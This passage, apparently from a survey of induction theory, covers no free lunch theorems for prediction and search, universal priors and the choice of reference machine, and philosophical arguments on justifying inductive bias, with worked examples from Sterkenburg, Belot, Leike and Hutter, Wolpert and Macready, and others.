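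$$-\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \mu_i(x) = -\log_2\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu_i(x)} \le -\log_2 w(i).$$

Sterkenburg uses this result to make precise the idea of a predictor that succeeds whenever any predictor in its pool does. If predictor $i$ has a weight of 1/1024, the mixture's total loss is at most 10 bits more than predictor $i$'s, even on a sequence of a billion bits. If predictor $i$ is certain of every bit and always right, the mixture can give the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most ten times, because each time adds at least 1 bit to its loss.

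The reference machine determines the universal prior's weights. According to *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011), the relevant constant for a machine $T$ is $2^{-l}$, where $l$ is the length of the code that makes the reference machine imitate $T$. The universal prior therefore loses at most $l$ bits more than a predictor based on $T$.

The bound holds on every sequence without any averaging. It is consistent with the no free lunch theorems because it only compares the mixture's loss with the losses of its own members. If a fair coin produces a million bits, every predictor loses at least a million bits on average, so a mixture guaranteed to stay within 10 bits of the others still predicts no better than chance.

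### Putnam's diagonal argument

It would be convenient to put all computable predictors into one mixture and run it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computer could run a predictor this good. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of his argument:

1. Take any computable predictor $p$, and start with an empty sequence.
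2. Compute the probabilities that $p$ gives to 0 and 1 as the next bit. At least one of them is 1/2 or less. Add that bit to the sequence.
3. Repeat step 2 forever. Since $p$ is computable, so is the resulting infinite sequence.
4. At every position, $p$ gave the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its predictions never converge to the truth and its total loss grows by at least 1 bit each time.
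5. Another computable predictor can carry out the same construction, and it predicts this sequence perfectly.

Laplace's rule, an old formula for estimating the bias of a coin, is a good example of a predictor that this construction defeats. After $t$ bits of which $k$ were 1s, it assigns probability $(k+1)/(t+2)$ to the next bit being 1. If we choose 0 whenever the two probabilities are equal, the construction goes as follows.

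| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The bits alternate forever. This pattern is simple, but Laplace's rule never detects it because it only counts the 1s so far. We could add a predictor for alternating bits, but the construction would then produce a different sequence that defeats the improved predictor.

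The argument does not apply to the mixture over all computable predictors, because that mixture is not itself computable. Leonid Levin found a wider class that contains mixtures of all its members: the distributions that a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. The class also allows for programs that stop printing. The universal prior belongs to this class, but a prediction is a ratio of two of its probabilities, and Sterkenburg proves that this ratio cannot be approximated from below. A computer can only produce estimates that eventually converge but may rise or fall before they do.

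To get a prediction, one has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg adds that for any computable method, however poor, there is a universal machine and a limit on computing time under which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, so being such an approximation doesn't by itself show that a method is good.

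### Belot's count of failures

For each computable predictor, Putnam's argument constructs one sequence on which it fails. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, asks how common such failures are, without putting a probability distribution on the sequences. He first considers methods that predict each bit outright, and counts a method as successful on an infinite sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

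Once a method stops making errors on a sequence, the rest of the sequence is exactly what the method predicts. So each finite beginning leads to only one sequence on which the method is right ever after. The finite beginnings are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the sequences on which the method succeeds are countable too. The set of all infinite sequences is uncountable, so every method, computable or not, fails on uncountably many. A predictor that picks whichever bit the universal prior makes more probable succeeds on all computable sequences, which are countable, but fails on nearly all others.

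Belot then relaxes the standard to allow infinitely many mistakes, as long as their share of all predictions tends to zero. Under this standard, a method that always predicts 1 succeeds on uncountably many sequences, because the bits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on can be anything if all the others are 1. To compare successes with failures, Belot uses the topological notion of a "meagre" set, which he explains with a game. Two players take turns adding as many bits as they like to a growing string. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the final infinite sequence out of the set.

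For any prediction method, the second player can keep the sequence out of the set of successes. On each turn, she doubles the length of the string by adding bits that the method predicts incorrectly, so at least half of the method's predictions up to that point are mistakes. This happens infinitely often, so the share of mistakes cannot tend to zero.

If the method is computable, so is her strategy. Belot uses this to show that even among computable sequences, those on which a computable method succeeds are incomparably rarer than those on which it fails. He also shows that every method has an opposite that succeeds only on sequences where the first fails, and that no method is best. Given a computable method and a computable list of sequences, one can build a method that learns the whole list and everything the first method learns, by switching between two strategies after each mistake.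 He extends the results to methods that forecast probabilities for data drawn from an unknown distribution.

A meagre set can still have probability one. With a fair coin, the share of 1s tends to 1/2 with probability one, yet the sequences for which this happens form a meagre set, because the second player can on each turn add enough 1s to make up two thirds of the string. So Belot doesn't need the even average, but "incomparably rarer" depends on his topological standard. A Bayesian can accept all his theorems and still be confident that the sequence in front of her is one of the rare ones her method can learn.

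That confidence is an assumption about the world. For the universal prior, the assumption is that a computable process, possibly with some randomness, generates the data. Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to judge whether this holds in nature. The assumption excludes most sequences, in Belot's sense of "most", but it barely constrains the next label in a small training set.

### Two machines that give opposite predictions

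Lattimore and Hutter describe their bias as universal because it favours no style of structured problem over another. The modulo-19 example shows that the rule it favours can still depend on the choice of universal machine. The rules $f_1(x) = x$ and $f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ both fit the three training labels and disagree everywhere else. On a hypothetical universal machine A, the shortest program for $f_1$ could have 10 bits and the shortest for $f_2$ could have 30. On another, machine B, these lengths could be reversed.

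| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight of $f_1$ | $2^{-10}$ | $2^{-30}$ |
| Prior weight of $f_2$ | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-10}$ |
| Probability of the three labels under $f_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the three labels under $f_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Odds after the three observations | $2^{20}$ to 1 for $f_1$ | $2^{20}$ to 1 for $f_2$ |
| Preferred label for the input 0 | 0 | 9 |

Counting only the shortest program for each function, Bayes' rule gives the odds on machine A as

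$$\frac{P_A(f_1 \mid \text{data})}{P_A(f_2 \mid \text{data})} = \frac{2^{-10}\times 1}{2^{-30}\times 1} = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

So two learners with the same data and the same theory of induction each give odds of about a million to one in favor of opposite answers. This is consistent with the invariance theorem as long as an interpreter between the machines is at least 20 bits long, and 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text.

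One more example would distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$ if they were the only candidates, but machine B could also have short programs for other functions. Suppose it has sixteen functions with programs of 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 25 bits. The first is $f_2$, which differs from $f_1$ at the first unseen input, and each of the others agrees with $f_1$ for one input longer than the one before. If $f_1$ is the true function, and we ignore all other functions, a learner on machine B gets all 16 unseen labels wrong, and by the time it settles on $f_1$ there are no inputs left. The dominance bound doesn't prevent this, because it only caps the learner's regret at 30 bits, and 16 mistakes can add up to less than that.

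*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes the same point with strings of bits. On a "natural" machine, a string of zeros is simpler than one that changes to ones partway through. On a "gruesome" machine, the string that changes is simpler. Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to prefer the natural machine, so it gives no reason to expect another zero after a run of zeros. Defenders reply that the predictions converge as data accumulate.

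### Universal priors with a chosen bias

The two machines above may look like an extreme case, but Ebtekar and colleagues note that universal priors can be distributed arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. A lemma from Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, shows how to get as close as one likes to any computable distribution. If $\xi$ is a universal mixture and $\rho$ is any computable distribution, then

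$$\xi' = 0.001\,\xi + 0.999\,\rho$$

is a universal mixture too. If $\rho$ puts all its probability on the labels of $f_2$, the new prior makes $f_2$ at least 999 times as probable as $f_1$, before the three observations and after them. The price is small. Every other hypothesis has a thousandth of its old weight, so the regret bounds get worse by only about 10 bits.

Some universal priors bring back the even average on small problems. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine that first reads $m$ extra random bits and uses them to scramble an agent's actions. The same trick works on a program's output. The new machine reads $m$ extra bits, runs the old machine on the rest of the input, and flips the $i$-th output bit if the $i$-th extra bit is 1. The extra bits are independent fair coin flips, so the first $m$ output bits are too. The machine is still universal, because it behaves exactly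 like the old one when all the extra bits are 0. But on any problem with two labels and at most $m$ inputs, all learners have the same average performance. The free lunch proof avoids this by fixing the machine first and then letting the number of inputs grow.

A bad prior does more harm to an agent that chooses its own actions than to a predictor, which sees the next bit whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which uses a universal prior over environments to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. They give it a "dogmatic" prior, which puts about half its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a prescribed policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. The agent then keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than a small reward $\varepsilon$ from doing so. Since it never deviates,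 it never finds out that deviating would not have ended its rewards.

Requiring a short interpreter, as Rathmanner and Hutter suggest, would not reliably rule out such machines. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the dogmatic machine can simulate the standard one with an interpreter of only 10 bits. The standard machine needs a longer interpreter to simulate the dogmatic one, because that interpreter has to describe the policy, but a simple policy has a short description. Leike and Hutter also describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to choose among machines by weighting each one by how easily others simulate it. He looked for weights that stay the same when the process is repeated, but no such weights exist.

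### Choosing a machine means choosing weights

A representation theorem explains why there is so much freedom. Sterkenburg, who credits the theorem to Wood and colleagues and to his own earlier work, states that two ways of defining a universal prior produce exactly the same class of priors. One can either feed random bits to a universal machine or mix all the distributions in Levin's class, using any computable weights that are positive and sum to at most one.

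The first part of a program specifies which other machine the universal machine imitates, and that machine reads the remaining bits. If the code for machine $i$ has $l_i$ bits, random input selects it with probability $2^{-l_i}$, which is its weight in the mixture. Conversely, someone who wants particular weights can design a universal machine that gives short codes to the favoured hypotheses. So we can describe the difference between the two machines in the modulo-19 example without mentioning programs, as a disagreement about which function is more probable.

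The theorem also weakens the link between universal priors and Occam's razor. Many other computable sources of random input bits give the same class of priors as a fair coin. If the coin comes up 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35 and a program consisting of a single 0 has a probability of 0.1, so the longer program gets more weight. Sterkenburg argues that universal priors predict well in the long run because of dominance, and that it is unclear what simplicity adds to the explanation.

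Averaging over all the machines doesn't avoid the choice, because someone has to choose the weights for the machines, and each choice of weights has the same effect as picking a single machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a predictor with a further prior over the machines. If that prior includes every universal machine, the result is the same class of priors that Solomonoff's method already gave.

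## Proofs about search and optimisation

An engineer looking for the wing shape with the least drag can test one shape and use the result to choose the next. Drag, as a function of shape, is the objective function. A black-box search is a method that learns about the objective function only through such tests. Hill climbing, for example, tests the neighbours of the current point, moves to the best of them and repeats.

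Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all black-box searches tie on average. They assume finitely many points and finitely many possible values, which holds for any search on a digital computer with numbers of fixed length. They also count only tests of new points. Their theorem says that for any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

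where the sum runs over all objective functions $f$, and $d_m^y$ is any sequence of values from the first $m$ tests. If a method involves no randomness, each probability is 1 or 0, so the sum counts the functions on which the method produces that sequence.

The number of functions that produce a given sequence of $m$ values is the same for every method. Suppose there are $n$ points and $k$ possible values. A method without randomness tests the same first point on every function, so a function can produce the sequence only if it takes the first value there. That value determines the second point, where the function must take the second value, and so on. The sequence fixes the function at $m$ points and leaves the other $n-m$ free, so exactly $k^{n-m}$ functions produce it.

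The tie also holds for methods that make random choices and for any score based on the observed values, such as the best value so far. On average, therefore, hill climbing is no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, which always moves to the worst neighbour. The theorem doesn't cover scores based on computing time.

### Three points and eight functions

There are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. Methods A and B both search for a point with the value 1. Method A tests the points in the order 1, 2, 3. Method B tests point 3 first. It then tests point 2 if the value at point 3 is 1, or point 1 if that value is 0, and tests the remaining point last.

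| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Values in A's order | Values in B's order | A's tests to find a 1 | B's tests to find a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | none found | none found |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

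Each of the eight possible sequences appears once in A's column and once in B's. Both methods need one test on four functions, two tests on two functions and three tests on one, for a total of 11 tests each. The totals are equal even though only B reacts to what it finds.

The methods don't win equally often, though. A is faster on three functions, by one test each time. B is faster on two, by two tests on one and one test on the other. Wolpert and Macready wrote in an earlier report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, that "loosely speaking" a method that wins on some functions loses on exactly as many others. The example shows why they needed the qualification. Their 1997 paper calls this kind of asymmetry a head-to-head minimax distinction. B sometimes beats A by two tests, and A never beats B by more than one, so someone who wants to limit how far her method can fall behind the other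 has a reason to choose B, even if she knows nothing about the function.

Many methods used in practice don't keep track of the points they have tested, so they test some twice. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that such methods don't meet the conditions of the theorem, and *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) concludes that free lunches therefore exist in practice. This is correct, but the gain comes only from avoiding repeated tests. If A tested every point twice before moving on, it would need 15 tests in total instead of 11. A method can avoid the repeats by keeping a list of the points it has tested, but the list doesn't help it choose which new point to try.

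### Searching compared with predicting

In supervised learning, the learner usually can't choose its examples and is scored on inputs it has not seen. A search algorithm chooses which points to test and is scored on those points, so it can do well without predicting anything if it happens to land on a good one.

When all functions are weighted equally, prediction is no better than guessing, but finding a good point, rather than the single best one, is fairly easy. Thomas English points out that good values in a highly random function are as common and as evenly spread as bad ones, so sampling points at random works very well. Suppose every point has a random whole-number value from 1 to 100. A searcher who wants a value of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 300 tests. A learner who has seen the same 300 values still has only a 1 per cent chance of guessing the next one.

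Strauss and Balasubramanian remark in *No Free Lunch*, in their commentary on the 1997 paper, that the two kinds of theorem still have the same source. When all functions count equally, the known values of a function carry no information about its other values, so a searcher has no reason to prefer one untested point to another. Wolpert and Macready add that a method's good results so far on a function are no reason to expect good results on the rest of it, which resembles Wolpert's argument about cross-validation.

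If the functions are not equally probable, a search method does well when it suits the probable ones, as in Wolpert's formula for learners. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. They think years of research have fitted the methods to the kinds of map researchers care about, although nobody has written down the distribution of those maps.

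### When exactly do all searches tie?

The tie also holds on some smaller sets of functions. On the three functions in the table that have exactly one 1, method A needs 3, 2 and 1 tests and method B needs 1, 3 and 2, so both average 2. But on the functions 001 and 011, A averages 2.5 tests and B averages 1.

The first set, unlike the second, is closed under permutation, which means that rearranging the values of any function in the set always gives a function in the set. Rearranging a function with a single 1 only moves the 1, so the result is still in the first set. But rearranging 001 can give 100, which is not in the second set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that when all functions in a set are equally probable, all non-revisiting searches perform equally well on average under every performance measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

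Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, counted these sets. Rearranging a function never changes how many points have each value. So a closed set that contains one function with two 1s must contain all functions with two 1s, and every closed set is made up of such complete groups. With $n$ points and $k$ values there are $\binom{n+k-1}{n}$ groups, which gives

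$$2^{\binom{n+k-1}{n}} - 1$$

non-empty closed sets. In the three-point case there are four groups, for zero, one, two and three 1s. This makes 15 closed sets out of 255, or about 6 per cent. With eight points, there are only 511 closed sets out of about $10^{77}$. The fraction is then about $4 \times 10^{-75}$. (Igel and Toussaint print a smaller figure for this case, below $10^{-170}$, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

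These numbers may be a poor guide to practice, because they weight all sets of functions equally and nearly all of those sets are arbitrary collections that no engineer will ever face. This is another uniform average, taken over sets of functions instead of over individual functions. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge the problem and ask whether the rare closed sets could be the important ones.

Their answer relies on most real search spaces having neighbouring points. For example, suppose the heights on a set of terrain maps range over 1,000 metres, but adjacent points never differ by more than 10 metres. Rearranging the heights could put the highest point next to the lowest, which would break the 10-metre limit, so no set of maps with this limit is closed under permutation. The same is true of a limit on the number of local minima (points lower than all their neighbours), provided the limit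 is below the largest number that rearranging could produce. This is better evidence than the count, because it uses a property that many practical problems plausibly have.

In the later paper *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint drop the assumption that all functions in the set are equally probable. They prove that all searches tie exactly when any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. For example, if 000 has a probability of 1/2 and each function with a single 1 has a probability of 1/6, the searches still tie. A distribution over functions picked at random meets this condition with probability zero.

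But breaking the condition guarantees only that some two searches differ on some performance measure, which may be of no practical interest. The proof takes two functions $f$ and $g$ that are rearrangements of each other and have different probabilities. One search goes through the points in a fixed order, and the other uses the order that makes $g$ produce the same sequence of values that $f$ produces for the first search. The performance measure gives 1 for this sequence and 0 for any other. The two searches then have different average scores, but nobody would care about such a measure. Igel and Toussaint therefore describe the possibility of a "free appetizer" instead of a free lunch. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) finds differences in efficiency between groups of algorithms on restricted sets of binary functions and presents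 this as a challenge to the theorem's universality, although the sharpened theorem already allows for such differences.

### Continuous search spaces

All these results assume finitely many points. Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud argued in *Continuous Lunches Are Free* that algorithms no longer tie when the points form a continuum, such as all the real numbers between 0 and 1. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* cites their result that an efficient algorithm can find, in four steps, the minimum of a two-dimensional sphere function, whose value at each point is the squared distance from an unknown centre.

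Four tests can be enough. Suppose the values at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are 5, 2 and 4. If the centre is $(c_1, c_2)$, subtracting the second value from the first gives $2c_1 - 1 = 3$, and subtracting the third from the first gives $2c_2 - 1 = 1$. The centre is therefore $(2,1)$, and the fourth test confirms it. The calculation works because the searcher knows that the function is a sphere function, and this knowledge would help just as much on a fine grid with finitely many points.

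Auger and Teytaud's general result assumes that the functions are measurable. Roughly, a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is measurable if, for every threshold, the fraction of points with values below it is well defined. Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, objects that this assumption is artificial and that the result depends entirely on it. Suppose a measurable function has low values on one part of the interval and high values on another, each of positive length. Some rearrangements scatter the low values over a set so irregular that it has no well-defined length, and the rearranged function is not measurable. A set of measurable functions can therefore be closed under permutation only if each function in it is constant except on a set of length zero. Vose points to his earlier work with Rowe and Wright, which proved a version of the tie for arbitrary search spaces.

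Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, take a position between the two. They give two examples of random functions on a continuum for which all search algorithms perform equally well. In one, the function's value at each point is independent of its values at all other points, and in the other, the function is a random constant. They say that Auger and Teytaud exclude both examples by assumption and leave a gap in their proof by confusing the randomness of the function with the randomness of the algorithm.

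Alabert and colleagues' replacement theorem covers measurable random functions whose values have finite variance. If all searches perform equally well on such a function, its values at any two points are equal with probability one. A search could start with any two points, so equal performance requires every pair of points to have equally correlated values. Alabert and colleagues show that this correlation approaches 1 as the points get closer together, so it must be 1 for every pair.

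Nobody disputes that ties are possible without measurability and nearly impossible with it. The disagreement is over whether measurability is a reasonable assumption. Alabert and colleagues argue that a function with independent values at every real number is useless as a model of anything. If the values follow a bell curve, the function almost certainly has no lowest value. This is a good reason to exclude such functions. But excluding them assumes that values at nearby points are related, which is a weak inductive bias, and the free lunch comes from that bias rather than from the number of points.

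### A free lunch under the universal prior

A universal prior gives rearranged functions different probabilities if some have shorter programs than others. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*, proved that such a prior breaks the tie between search algorithms, and that the tie also fails for sets that contain only functions with sufficiently short descriptions. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, call Streeter's conditions highly technical and prove a version that depends only on the number of points.

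They give each function the probability

$$\mathbf{m}(f) = c \cdot 2^{-K(f \mid X, Y)},$$

where $K(f \mid X, Y)$ is the complexity of $f$ given the list of points $X$ and the list of possible values $Y$, and the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

The proof uses functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point on the list, a program of some fixed length $c_f$ can print the function, however long the list is. But there are $n$ such functions and too few short programs to print them all, so at least one function has a complexity of $\log_2 n - 1$ or more. Once $n$ exceeds $2^{c_f + 1}$, that function and the first one have different probabilities even though they are rearrangements of each other. By Igel and Toussaint's condition, the searches can then no longer all perform equally well.

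If $c_f$ were 50 bits, the proof would need more than $2^{51}$ points, or about 2.3 quadrillion. The proof also shows only that a difference exists under some performance measure. Everitt and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for the number of tests needed to find the maximum, the measure a searcher usually cares about. This theorem shows that at some stage of a search on a large enough space, two untested points have different probabilities of being the maximum, so it matters which one the searcher tries first.

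### Needles in haystacks

The size of the advantage is another matter. Everitt and colleagues prove that for every computable search method $a$ there is a constant $c_a > 0$ such that the expected number of tests needed to find the maximum is at least

$$c_a \cdot n$$

for every number of points $n$. Doubling the size of the space doubles this minimum. Like Putnam's argument about prediction, the proof turns the method against itself. A short program can simulate the method on every possible function and print one on which it finds the maximum only at the very last test. The length of this program doesn't depend on $n$, so the bad function keeps at least a fixed share of the probability as the space grows.

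If the method has a 100-bit description, the constant $c_a$ is around $2^{-100}$. For a space of a million points, the theorem then guarantees only that the search takes at least a tiny fraction of one test.

A second bound also applies to methods that no computer can run, including the ideal search under the universal prior. It uses needle-in-a-haystack functions, which equal 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. Every test before the needle is found returns 0 and gives no hint about where to look next. If all $n$ positions are equally probable, any search takes $(n+1)/2$ tests on average, or 2 in the three-point example.

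Needle functions are hard to search, but they are simple. To describe one, a program has to say that it is a needle function, which takes a fixed number of bits, and give the needle's position, which takes at most about $\log_2 n$ bits. By comparison, a typical function with values 0 and 1 takes about $n$ bits. Suppose the fixed part is 20 bits. Each needle function then has a weight of at least about $2^{-20}/n$, and since there are $n$ of them, their combined weight is at least about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million, however large the space is. In general, if $c_{\text{needle}}$ is their guaranteed share, the expected number of tests is at least

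$$c_{\text{needle}} \cdot \frac{n+1}{2}.$$

In a space of $2^{40}$ points, or about a trillion, a share of $2^{-20}$ adds roughly 524,000 tests to the average.

Both bounds grow in proportion to $n$, as does the average for random search on needle functions, so the universal prior can improve on random search only by a constant factor. However, these averages can be misleading. In the trillion-point example, the bound is compatible with a search that finds the maximum within ten tests on every function except the one-in-a-million needles. Everitt and colleagues similarly warn against pessimism, because the constants in both theorems are probably very small in practice.

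The same functions are easy for a learner. One that always predicts 0 on a needle function makes only one mistake, no matter how many inputs there are. This is partly why Lattimore and Hutter could bound a classifier's error by the complexity of the true function. A searcher has to find the one point that this learner gets wrong. It also has to choose, at each test, between exploring the function and trying the point that currently looks best, a trade-off that a passive learner does not face. Everitt and colleagues conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone does not measure how hard a function is to optimise, and that a new criterion is needed.

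### How the reference machine affects the search

The reference machine determines which functions have short programs, and so which points a searcher should test first. If the shortest program for the needle at the first point is 7 bits shorter than the one for the needle at the last point, the needle is $2^7 = 128$ times as likely to be at the first point as at the last. Another machine could give the opposite odds, as in the modulo-19 example.

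The choice of universal machine also determines how large the space must be before any search can outperform another. As with prediction, some machines restore the even average on small problems, so all searches tie. On larger spaces, the advantage can still be negligible. Mixing a universal prior with another computable distribution, as Leike and Hutter do, can put 99.9 per cent of the probability on needle functions, with the needle equally likely to be anywhere. No search could then reduce the average number of tests by more than about 0.1 per cent compared with random search.

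## Philosophical arguments about justifying a bias

Two learners with different reference machines can give opposite predictions from the same data, and neither has made a mathematical mistake. If one of them is more reasonable, the proofs so far don't show why. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several reasons for preferring some biases to others, and some have concluded that no ultimate reason exists.

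### Justification relative to a model

The no free lunch theorems treat a learning algorithm as a function whose only input is the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call such algorithms "data-only" and argue that many standard methods are different because they need a model as a second input. The rule "pick the candidate with the fewest training errors" needs a list of candidates, and Bayes' rule needs a prior. On this view, the bias is in the model, which the user supplies anew for each problem, and the method only has to make good use of the model it is given.

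For cross-validation, the second input is a list of candidate methods. In a simplified version, the researcher trains $m$ candidates on the first half of $n$ examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half. If $E_k$ is the expected error of candidate $k$ after this training, Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that the expected error of the candidate kept is at most

$$\min_k E_k + \sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}.$$

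With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the second term is about 2.1 percentage points. With a million candidates it is only 3.7 points. By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the most errors, picks one nearly as bad as the worst on the list. So anyone who hopes the list contains a good candidate has a reason to use cross-validation but not anti-cross-validation.

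This bound, like the earlier one for rules with few training errors, is compatible with learners tying on the uniform average, where even the best candidate is close to chance.

A reviewer of Sterkenburg and Grünwald's paper asked whether such methods have biases of their own, whatever the model. Picking the candidate with the fewest training errors, for example, assumes that the evidence so far is not misleading. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, but they trace this bias to an assumption in the problem statement, that all examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. That assumption cannot fully account for the bias, because Wolpert's theorem also allows independent draws, and picking the candidate with the fewest errors still does no better on average than picking the one with the most. The user must also believe that some candidate on the list is clearly better than chance.

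What justifies that belief? Someone who searches the straight lines and someone who searches a scrambled class of functions can use the same method, and each has a justification relative to their model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume made a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, as a prediction about tomorrow's oatmeal needs one about oatmeal, but it doesn't follow that all inductive inferences need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature.

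This replaces a circle with a regress, since the assumption about oatmeal came from earlier inferences with assumptions of their own. Samir Okasha finds the regress less troubling because no step relies on one enormous, untestable claim about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think this settles the matter, because the chain of assumptions soon leads out of machine learning and back to Hume's original problem. They conclude that the no free lunch theorems don't make that problem worse.

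Their argument works best when a user can write the model down. They admit that separating method from model is much harder in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

### Simplicity as a rule of method and as a claim about the world

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that the common advice to pick a simple model can mean two different things.

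Simplicity can be a property of a class of functions. A class is simple in this sense if it cannot fit arbitrary labels. When there are two labels, the VC dimension measures this. Learning theory proves that a learner with a simple class probably has about the same error on new data as on its training data. This supports the methodological rule of using a simple class if you want that guarantee. The rule applies even if the world isn't simple. But it assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature.

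The rule requires little because it guarantees only a reliable estimate of the learner's error, not a low error. A class that contains only $f_2$, the cubic rule from the modulo-19 example, is as simple as a class can be, but a learner that uses it may be wrong nearly every time.

A simple class can contain functions that aren't simple, and a short formula doesn't make a class simple. For example, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one adjustable number, $\alpha$, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a suitable $\alpha$ can put any number of well-placed points above or below zero in any pattern.

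"Simple" can also describe an individual function, and recent explanations of neural networks rely on this meaning. Large networks can fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still do well on new inputs, which is known as benign interpolation. Guarantees based on simple classes cannot explain this. Suppose the labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier has an error of 10 per cent. A network that fits all its training labels has a training error of zero, so its error on new inputs exceeds its training error by at least 10 percentage points, however much data it has.

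Many researchers therefore suggest that training picks out the simplest of the functions that fit, where "simplest" may mean the smoothest, the one with the smallest weights or the one with the shortest program. Sterkenburg and colleagues examine the further claim that simpler functions predict better. They know of no theorem that establishes this for individual functions, as learning theory does for classes of functions, and they see little prospect of one because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The claim is therefore a substantive assumption about which functions are likely to be true. They argue that calling it Occam's razor makes it look like the familiar rule of method.

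Some theorems come close to justifying a bias. Some bounds apply to a single trained network and are tight if the network compresses well relative to a prior chosen beforehand. Similarly, Lattimore and Hutter's bound for the simplest labelling that fits the data is small only if the true function has a short program on the chosen machine. Both show what follows if true functions tend to be simple in a given language.

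Sterkenburg and colleagues consider ways to defend the assumption. Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and accepts that the principle has no further justification. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but that this simplicity was supposed to explain the success. Another defence is that people make data simple by how they classify, measure and standardise things. This claim is more modest and easier to check for a particular dataset, but it explains less about lightly curated internet text.

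### Following the methods with the best record

If no argument shows which bias is right, perhaps a learner can choose one based on past results. Hans Reichenbach tried an argument of this type in the twentieth century. He accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but thought it might be provable that induction succeeds whenever success is possible. Sterkenburg judges Reichenbach's version unconvincing. Gerhard Schurz has defended a stronger one, most fully in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019).

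Schurz's "meta-inductivist" watches the predictions of other methods and combines them, giving more weight to those that have done well. In the version that Sterkenburg describes, each method's weight changes after every outcome $x_t$ according to

$$w_{t+1}(i) = \frac{w_t(i)\,p_i(x_t)}{Z},$$

where $p_i(x_t)$ is the probability that method $i$ gave to the outcome that occurred, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. For example, suppose three methods always give a 1 the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and start with equal weights. After three 1s in a row, their weights are about 0.85, 0.15 and 0.001, and the combined probability of another 1 is 0.84. If three 0s follow, the second method's weight rises to 0.91.

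The guarantee has the same form as the dominance bound for mixtures. If there are $m$ methods with equal starting weights, then on every sequence of $n$ outcomes

$$\frac{L_{\text{meta}} - \min_i L_i}{n} \le \frac{\log_2 m}{n},$$

where $L$ is the total loss in bits. With 1,000 methods the meta-inductivist loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them, which is 0.001 bits per prediction after 10,000 predictions. This requires no assumption about the world. Schurz doesn't claim to show that induction will work, only that nobody who follows this strategy will do much worse than the best method available to them.

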